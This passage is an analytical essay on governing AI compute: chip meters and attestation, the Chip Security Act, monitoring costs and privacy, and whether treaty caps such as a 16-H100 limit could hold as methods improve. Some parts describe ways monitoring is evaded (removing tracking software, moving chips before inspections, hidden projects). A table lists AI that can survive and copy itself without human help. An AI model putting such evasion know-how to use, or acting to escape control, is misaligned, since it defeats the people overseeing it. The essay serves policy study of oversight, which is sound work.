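A meter would count operations, the unit AI laws use for their thresholds. The H100 already has counters for this, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and the owner's software can access them. One proposed design would scatter 10,000 security circuits of 40,000 transistors each across a chip. Together they would take up 0.5% of an H100's transistors, so space is not a problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely.

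The replacement formula suggests that the second stage could be faster. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, metered chips would make up 84% of all computing power two years after they went on sale. But the same growth would enlarge the stock of unmetered chips while the meter was being developed, to four times today's size if development took 18 months and 39 times if it took four years. Ansari also warns that chipmaking may by then have spread to more countries, leaving fewer buyers dependent on makers that could be required to fit a meter.

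Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about its own condition. NVIDIA already sells chips that can provide part of this information. Its Fleet Intelligence service, free to owners of its data centre chips, collects figures on their power use, temperature, workload and faults. It also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. The figures are available for Hopper and later generations, but the daily check works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper owners will get the check only when they buy new chips, which is a small example of the replacement effect.

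Proof that a chip is genuine does not show what it has been computing. To show that, the chip would have to certify the program and data it ran, and Ansari notes that the H100's protected mode does not support work spread over several chips. The largest training runs use many thousands. An expiring licence would go further and let a government stop a chip from working. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed once its licence expired. All these controls would also have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list this as an open requirement in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

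Regulators could also attach some kinds of monitoring device to chips already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure a data centre's power use. An inspector could compare both with what the owner says the chips are doing. Nobody has yet built and tested most of this equipment. The paper also proposes protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, which need no new hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify an agreement on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assessment already assumes that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites and that methods will improve quickly.

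### The Chip Security Act

The compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York rely on developers' reports rather than on anything in the chips. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, comes closer to regulating the hardware itself. It would make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking or counting advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an annual defence bill for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

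The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, resisted the tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not comment on his account, but its later conduct supports it. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, so that it could verify where the chips are. The service monitored more than 100,000 chips at that point, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia had sold about seven million Hopper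 and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and 100,000 would be less than 2% of them.

Fleet Intelligence depends on a program that the owner installs and a smuggler can remove. Nvidia would still know from the missing reports which customer to visit. The company says it will continue to inspect chips at customers' sites.

The bill requires less than its supporters' talk of tracking suggests. Rehman (2026), in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that location signals are only one of several methods permitted by the version a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could instead accept periodic inspections, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The requirement would take effect up to a year after the act became law, but it refers to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment.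 That wording could tie the requirement to the technology of the year the act passed, much as the supercomputer rules were tied to one number.

The act would also leave out most AI computing power, because it covers chips that go abroad and 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States. The duty would apply to a chip already abroad only if its owner sent it to another country or passed it on. Foster plans a broader bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate any advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect.

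### Cheaper records, sensors and analysis

Better hardware also makes monitoring cheaper. In *Recording Everything*, John Villasenor (2011) calculated that the price of storing a gigabyte of data fell from $85,000 in 1984 (in 2011 dollars) to five cents in 2011, or about tenfold every four years. At the 2011 price, a government could store a year of one person's phone calls for 17 cents. Storage prices have fallen more slowly since then.

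In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani compared the costs of different ways police can follow a suspect. A team of officers in cars cost $275 an hour. A GPS tracker on the suspect's car cost $10 an hour over one day and 36 cents an hour over 28 days, because most of the cost was upfront.

Inspectors of data centres benefit from the same arithmetic. If each of 100,000 chips sent a 1,000-byte record every minute, a year of records would come to about 53,000 gigabytes. Storing them would cost about $2,600 even at 2011 prices, while a cluster of that size costs billions of dollars. The volume of records also grows only in proportion to the number of chips, which grows more slowly than computing power.

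Software can do much of the work of detecting AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that did this with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests took place in data centres whose owners cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on owners who disguise their work. Power use alone is a weak clue, since a weather simulation can use as much power as a training run.

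Governments already use image analysis to find things owners have not declared. In 2022 the French tax authority found more than 20,000 unregistered swimming pools by running image-recognition software on aerial photographs. The best public example for data centres is still the satellite tracking by Epoch AI, a research group rather than a regulator. Harack and colleagues point out that satellite images show the broad shape of a country's investment but not what its computers are doing.

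Even when computing is cheap, regulators still need people and permission to carry out inspections. Better sensors might have helped the US officials who visited exported supercomputers in China tell what the machines were doing, but the Chinese government would still have decided when they could visit.

### A few large sites or everyone

Following people was once so expensive that police could follow only a few, which protected the rest from surveillance. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new method breaches a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Methods that get exponentially cheaper will cross that threshold repeatedly. O'Gara and colleagues warn that controls in AI chips could likewise give governments a new way to watch citizens and suppress lawful activity. Companies also fear that such controls could expose their trade secrets.

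Supporters reply that regulating frontier AI does not require watching the public. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so the proposals would not cover students, small companies or owners of personal computers. According to O'Gara and colleagues, fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2023 was a high-end AI chip for data centres. Inspectors could measure the electricity used by every large data centre without reading anyone's messages.

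This is a good answer for rules about the largest training runs. It is weaker for Foster's licensing plan, which would apply to advanced chips wherever they are, and for any rule whose threshold stays fixed while smaller sites grow past it. Large data centres also hold a lot of private data, because the chips used to train models can also be used to answer customers' questions. A count of operations reveals little about those customers, but proof of which data a chip processed could reveal a lot. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so a government has to decide how much certainty it needs.

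Controls that can disable a chip raise a further problem, because they give whoever holds the keys power over computers in other countries, including some that a hospital or bank might depend on. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a control. Some proposals would let a majority of a group of governments decide, though Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

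## Whether a lasting cap would need ever tighter control

A rule that lasts a few years can rely on large data centres being hard to hide. Some people want a cap on AI that would last for decades, because they fear that someone will build a system far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control it. The longer a cap has to hold, the more technical progress works against it. Suppose that training a forbidden model takes C operations today and that methods improve by a factor of a each year. After t years the same model takes

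C(t) = C / a^t

operations, so inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Better hardware also makes each group cheaper and cuts the space and electricity it needs. If both trends continue, the forbidden work will eventually fit on equipment that millions of people own. Governments would then have to watch all that equipment or give up the cap, unless they had stopped the progress first.

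### Rivals who would not stop

An older argument against such caps concerns rivalry between states, not the size of computers. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) argued that governments could not regulate AI research without empowering "the worst nations on earth", because computing power had become central to military technology. He also thought fears of uncontrollable machines were overblown, so he saw little benefit from regulation to offset that harm.

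This argument assumes that some countries would continue while others stopped. A treaty that every major power could verify would address that, but Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that nobody could verify one. Inspectors can partly control nuclear weapons, he writes, because enrichment plants are large and uranium has to pass through supply chains. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, though companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. He argues that AI leaves none, because a data centre training a model looks the same as one forecasting the weather, the methods are public, and anyone with a credit card can rent chips and work from a bedroom.

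This is wrong for the largest models. Epoch AI has measured data centres in Tennessee and Inner Mongolia from satellite images. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because advanced AI needs so much of it. Koonin is right that the outside of a building does not reveal what its chips are computing, which is why treaty proposals would send inspectors inside. He is also right that a fixed level of capability would eventually be achievable in a bedroom laboratory if methods keep improving. Size matters politically too. Harack and colleagues, who are otherwise fairly hopeful about verification, expect severe political barriers to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons.

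Koonin makes two further arguments that would apply even if inspection worked. First, countries tend to abandon agreements that become expensive, as many did with greenhouse gas targets, and AI brings military as well as economic advantages. Second, voters would have to give up better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development under a cap, whereas few people feel a loss when their country forgoes nuclear weapons.

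Fast growth strengthens the first of these arguments because it increases the reward for cheating. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that cheated for two years while its rivals stayed at the cap would have about six times as much as they did. Koonin wants governments to accept that capable AI is coming, protect infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, seek narrow agreements (for example, against AI designed to attack nuclear command systems), and make American developers document their tests and incidents.

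### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft the kind of treaty that Koonin considers futile. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could well cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

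The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold, which triggers duties rather than a ban. The treaty would have stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

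To enforce these limits, the coalition would allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of monitoring only new chips and waiting for them to outnumber the old, because they think the danger depends on how much unmonitored computing power exists, however small its share of the total.

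The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Its drafters think such bans are normally a bad idea but give three reasons for this one. First, if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate, until consumer computers become dangerous. Second, progress can come in jumps. The transformer design alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone may find a different approach that needs far less computing power than today's.

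Scher and colleagues think a research ban would be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the research. Under their proposed treaty, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no political will for such a treaty.

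### What 16 H100s can do in a year

In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In a year, which has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore perform

16 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than a third of what Meta used to train the small Llama 3 8B model of 2024. The cluster would need five years to reach the treaty's ban at 10^24, so at first the limit on chips supports the ban well. But the cluster would pass 10^22 in 18 days, so the rule requiring approval for medium-sized runs would depend largely on owners' honesty.

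A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the one for xAI's Grok-3 in 2025, is 2,500 times as large as the cluster's yearly output. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, the cluster can produce an equally capable model in a one-year run after

t = ln 2,500 / ln a

years. The table also gives the time for 100 such clusters working together, which reduces the gap to 25-fold. It assumes that they lose nothing by training over the internet, which is optimistic.

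| Yearly improvement in methods | One cluster of 16 H100s | 100 linked clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 19.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 3× | 7.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 10× | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 60× | 1.9 years | 0.8 years |

The slowest rate is the upper limit that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found for very small models. Sixteen H100s could train a much larger model than any they tested, so the true rate for such a cluster is probably higher. The fastest rate is the top of the range that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites. Even at a moderate rate of threefold a year, a treaty signed now would need a tighter limit on chips within a decade.

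After that, the cap would have to keep tightening. If methods improved threefold a year, the permitted cluster would shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to one in two and a half years. If they improved tenfold a year, this would take 14 months. A stricter initial limit would help little, since halving it to eight H100-equivalents would delay the problem by less than eight months at the threefold rate.

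The limit applies to combined performance, so better chips do not directly weaken it. The faster the chips, the fewer someone is allowed to own. Measured by total processing performance, five of Nvidia's B300s already exceed the limit, and if performance per chip grows 1.6-fold a year, a single chip will exceed it by about 2029.

Better chips make a permitted cluster cheaper and easier to hide. Sixteen H100-equivalents draw about 14 kilowatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2. If computing per watt grows 40% a year and computing per dollar grows 49%, then in seven years a cluster with the same capacity will draw about 1.3 kilowatts, as much as a small electric heater, and cost about $30,000. More people could then own a cluster at the limit, and more could link several together.

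Even a much looser cap runs into this problem. *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP and argues that checking it would need only a handful of large companies to cooperate. Aguirre concedes that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters, perhaps even single chips, under the rules, and that better methods might require a lower limit, but he would accept both to gain time.

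The treaty's ban on research would therefore matter more than its limit on chips. If the ban slowed progress in methods to a tenth of its usual pace, methods would improve by about 12% a year instead of threefold, and the 7.1 years in the table would become 71.

### What governments could not undo

Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

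| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new approaches to AI, including longer computation for each answer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; dependence on AI and public support for it; a less favourable balance of power between states |
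| Possible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to admit inspectors; lack of deterrence |

The five developments Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all concern knowledge or software. Chips wear out, and governments can trace some of them, but nobody can recall a training method once it is public. The hardware developments are easier to reverse, although Barnett warns that very wide distribution of chips might be irreversible in practice. He also notes that a growing number of chips are spread widely, even though most computing power remains in a few large data centres.

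A cap can also fail suddenly, before methods have improved enough for small clusters to train dangerous models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, a government that wants to prevent its use has to worry about clusters thousands of times smaller than those it was watching before.

Deleting the model would not reassure a rival government, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, which he defines broadly to include any model that could substantially help to develop a more harmful one.

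If it becomes possible to train a model across several clusters that are each below the limit, Barnett suggests limiting clusters' memory as well as their speed, lowering the permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The last two would mean watching more people. For now he recommends milder steps, such as selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. He advises governments to take these steps early because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is.

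### A cap with an end date

A cap does not have to last forever if governments can make use of the delay. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that both governments would control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. Developers would train better models under a ceiling that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when models were about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use these models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

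Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country which hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build AI that gave it a decisive advantage. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 1.5% would be 300,000, enough to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. The plan therefore could not keep the capabilities of 2025 from a government that cheated, and relies instead on the distance between those capabilities and superintelligence.

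It also relies on growth in the monitored stock. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, reports that the plan would let production of computing power grow up to fourfold a year, faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. If the whole stock grew at that rate, a hidden project that could not get new chips would see its share fall from 1.5% to about 0.02% in three years. The reviewer still doubts that governments could suppress hidden projects, because the estimates of how much computing power one would need are guesses.

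A hidden project would gain more from better methods than from its old chips. Plan A requires developers to publish their research so that no company gains a decisive lead, but a hidden project could read that research too. The planners try to limit how much this helps by having most progress come from larger computers, which a hidden project cannot copy.

Alexander accepts the long-run argument against a permanent cap. Once ordinary university hardware can train a dangerous model, he writes, countries that distrust each other can no longer rely on a deal, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Completely stopping progress in chips and methods might require measures that look authoritarian, so Plan A is meant to finish within a couple of decades. If researchers had not learned to make superintelligence safe by then, governments would face the same choice with less time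 left.

### Phones and personal computers

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies to people who fear that Plan A would lead to licences for laptops. He argues that linking consumer devices is so inefficient that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, more than even the Chinese government could enlist in secret. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips rather than phones.

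Consumer hardware would become a concern if its total computing power roughly doubled from today's level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments could then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that the chips cannot train AI. Nobody would need a licence to own a phone, though phones might cost more for a while.

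The problem is probably closer than either of Alexander's numbers implies. Doubling by 2035 means growth of about 8% a year, but he also writes that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year. If that held for consumer devices and people kept spending the same amount on them, the total would double in about two years.

The 5–10% figure also assumes today's methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the share of today's devices needed for the same capability falls to around 0.1% after four years. That is still millions of devices, but regulators who wait for the hardware to double could act too late. Alexander's figures therefore support a temporary cap that also slows research, but not a permanent cap on computing power alone.

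### Stopping Moore's law

Some supporters of a long pause think that even a permanent cap would not need to intrude on ordinary people. They argue that if home computers were about to become capable of dangerous training, governments could stop work on more efficient chips and methods. In the decades before then, governments could develop computers that protect their owners' privacy but block dangerous programs. Some of these supporters think today's home computers are more than a century of progress away from that capability.

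Critics expect that within 10 to 15 years, equipment too small to count as a data centre will be able to train today's frontier models. The calculation for 16 H100s supports their estimate if research continues at its usual pace. The longer estimate is plausible only if governments also slow research drastically.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that states could slow progress in chips because so few factories make the fastest ones. The essay was written mostly around 2012 and is about simulating human brains on computers, but its argument applies to any work that needs fast chips. Small disruptions at these factories have had large effects. In 2010 a power failure of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba plant cut the world's output of flash memory that quarter by an estimated 7.5%.

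Floods in Thailand in 2011 struck a region that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. For one large buyer, the backup company Backblaze, the cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its earlier level. If research had continued during the shortage, prices might then have fallen unusually fast and caught up with the old trend. Gwern's forecasts assumed that prices would not catch up, and they fell even more slowly than he forecast. This suggests that an interruption can delay progress permanently.

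Gwern thinks terrorists could not achieve much, because chip factories are easy to guard against small groups and companies would rebuild elsewhere. A competitive factory would also be hard to hide, because it needs tens of megawatts of electricity and large amounts of ultrapure water. States have the power to close factories or ban research. Nuclear history partly supports this, because states have kept the most advanced bomb designs from spreading better than the simplest ones. The argument that concentration makes chipmaking easier to control is stronger now, because only three companies make leading-edge chips.

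Whether states would use this power is less certain. Gwern predicts that none will ever attack chip factories to delay AI, since the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme even when it alone had the bomb. He thought in 2012 that China was unlikely to join an agreement, because its government depended on economic growth and distrusted international rules. He also acknowledges that slower growth leaves people poorer and that poverty causes deaths.

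Even a complete halt to chip progress would not be enough to make a cap last. In the example of 16 H100s, the 7.1 years come entirely from better methods, so the figure would be the same if chips stopped improving, though the cluster would still cost about $500,000 and use as much electricity as several homes. A halt might slow research indirectly if better methods help mainly in larger runs, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest. To make a cap last, governments would probably have to restrain both chips and research.

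### General-purpose chips, liberty and research

Controls on chips would affect more people than comparisons with nuclear materials suggest. Uranium has few large-scale uses besides bombs and electricity, and a government can account for it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. Chips that can train AI also render films, simulate weather and run games. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* finds that some gaming processors can replace data centre chips for demanding work. By total processing performance, 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards match 16 H100s, although the slower links between the gaming cards would make them worse at training.

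One proposed solution is to let powerful chips run only programs that carry an approved digital signature. iPhones and games consoles already work this way, and most owners do not mind. But companies chose those restrictions, and anyone who dislikes them can buy an unrestricted computer. If the law required every powerful chip to check for signatures, whoever issued them would decide which programs the public could run on those chips. The requirement would be much less intrusive if it covered only AI chips.

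Alexander compares Plan A's rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections. These controls cause patients paperwork and occasional shortages, but they don't require a police state. He guesses that chipmaking would go from having an average level of regulation to being among the most regulated 5% of industries. The comparison works for chips in large data centres, but less well once the dangerous quantity is small enough for a private person to own, because police would have to enforce the rules in homes, as they do with illegal drugs.

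*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that monitoring large data centres already threatens privacy if most of the economy depends on AI. The plan would give inspectors physical access to unencrypted data passing between chips. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would run consumer services with a firm guarantee that nobody keeps the conversations, while up to 100 billion would run without one. The planners replied that other paths would be worse for privacy, and that their plan would still work if far more computing power came with that guarantee.

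The critique also points out that each government could cripple the other's economy by shutting down its chips, and that the plan sets out no procedure for settling disputes before a shutdown. Experts may disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous, whereas radar can show whether someone has launched a missile. The planners answered that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than none.

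Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for their treaty. They accept that a government could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, and propose to limit this through narrow legal authority and shared international control. They argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to liberty. This is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else would be accepting a definite loss of liberty to prevent one that might not happen.

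Restrictions on research raise the hardest questions, because a new method may begin as an idea and a small experiment. The nuclear precedent is of limited help, because governments keep weapons designs secret but have long let scientists study and publish on lasers that might one day make it cheaper to enrich uranium. AI research also attracts many more people than bomb design does. Supporters of a ban reply that a government doesn't need to stop every hobbyist, since serious progress takes industrial investment, and companies won't invest in results they can't publish or use.

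The planners at AI Futures Project also describe an alternative to Plan A, called Plan S, in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and slows at least tenfold. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that a taboo would probably not be enough. It says that the line between permitted and forbidden research would be much harder to draw in computer science than in cloning, and that a tenfold slowdown would probably take massive AI-assisted surveillance. It predicts only a limited period between when AI can do this surveillance and when it is too late to slow down.
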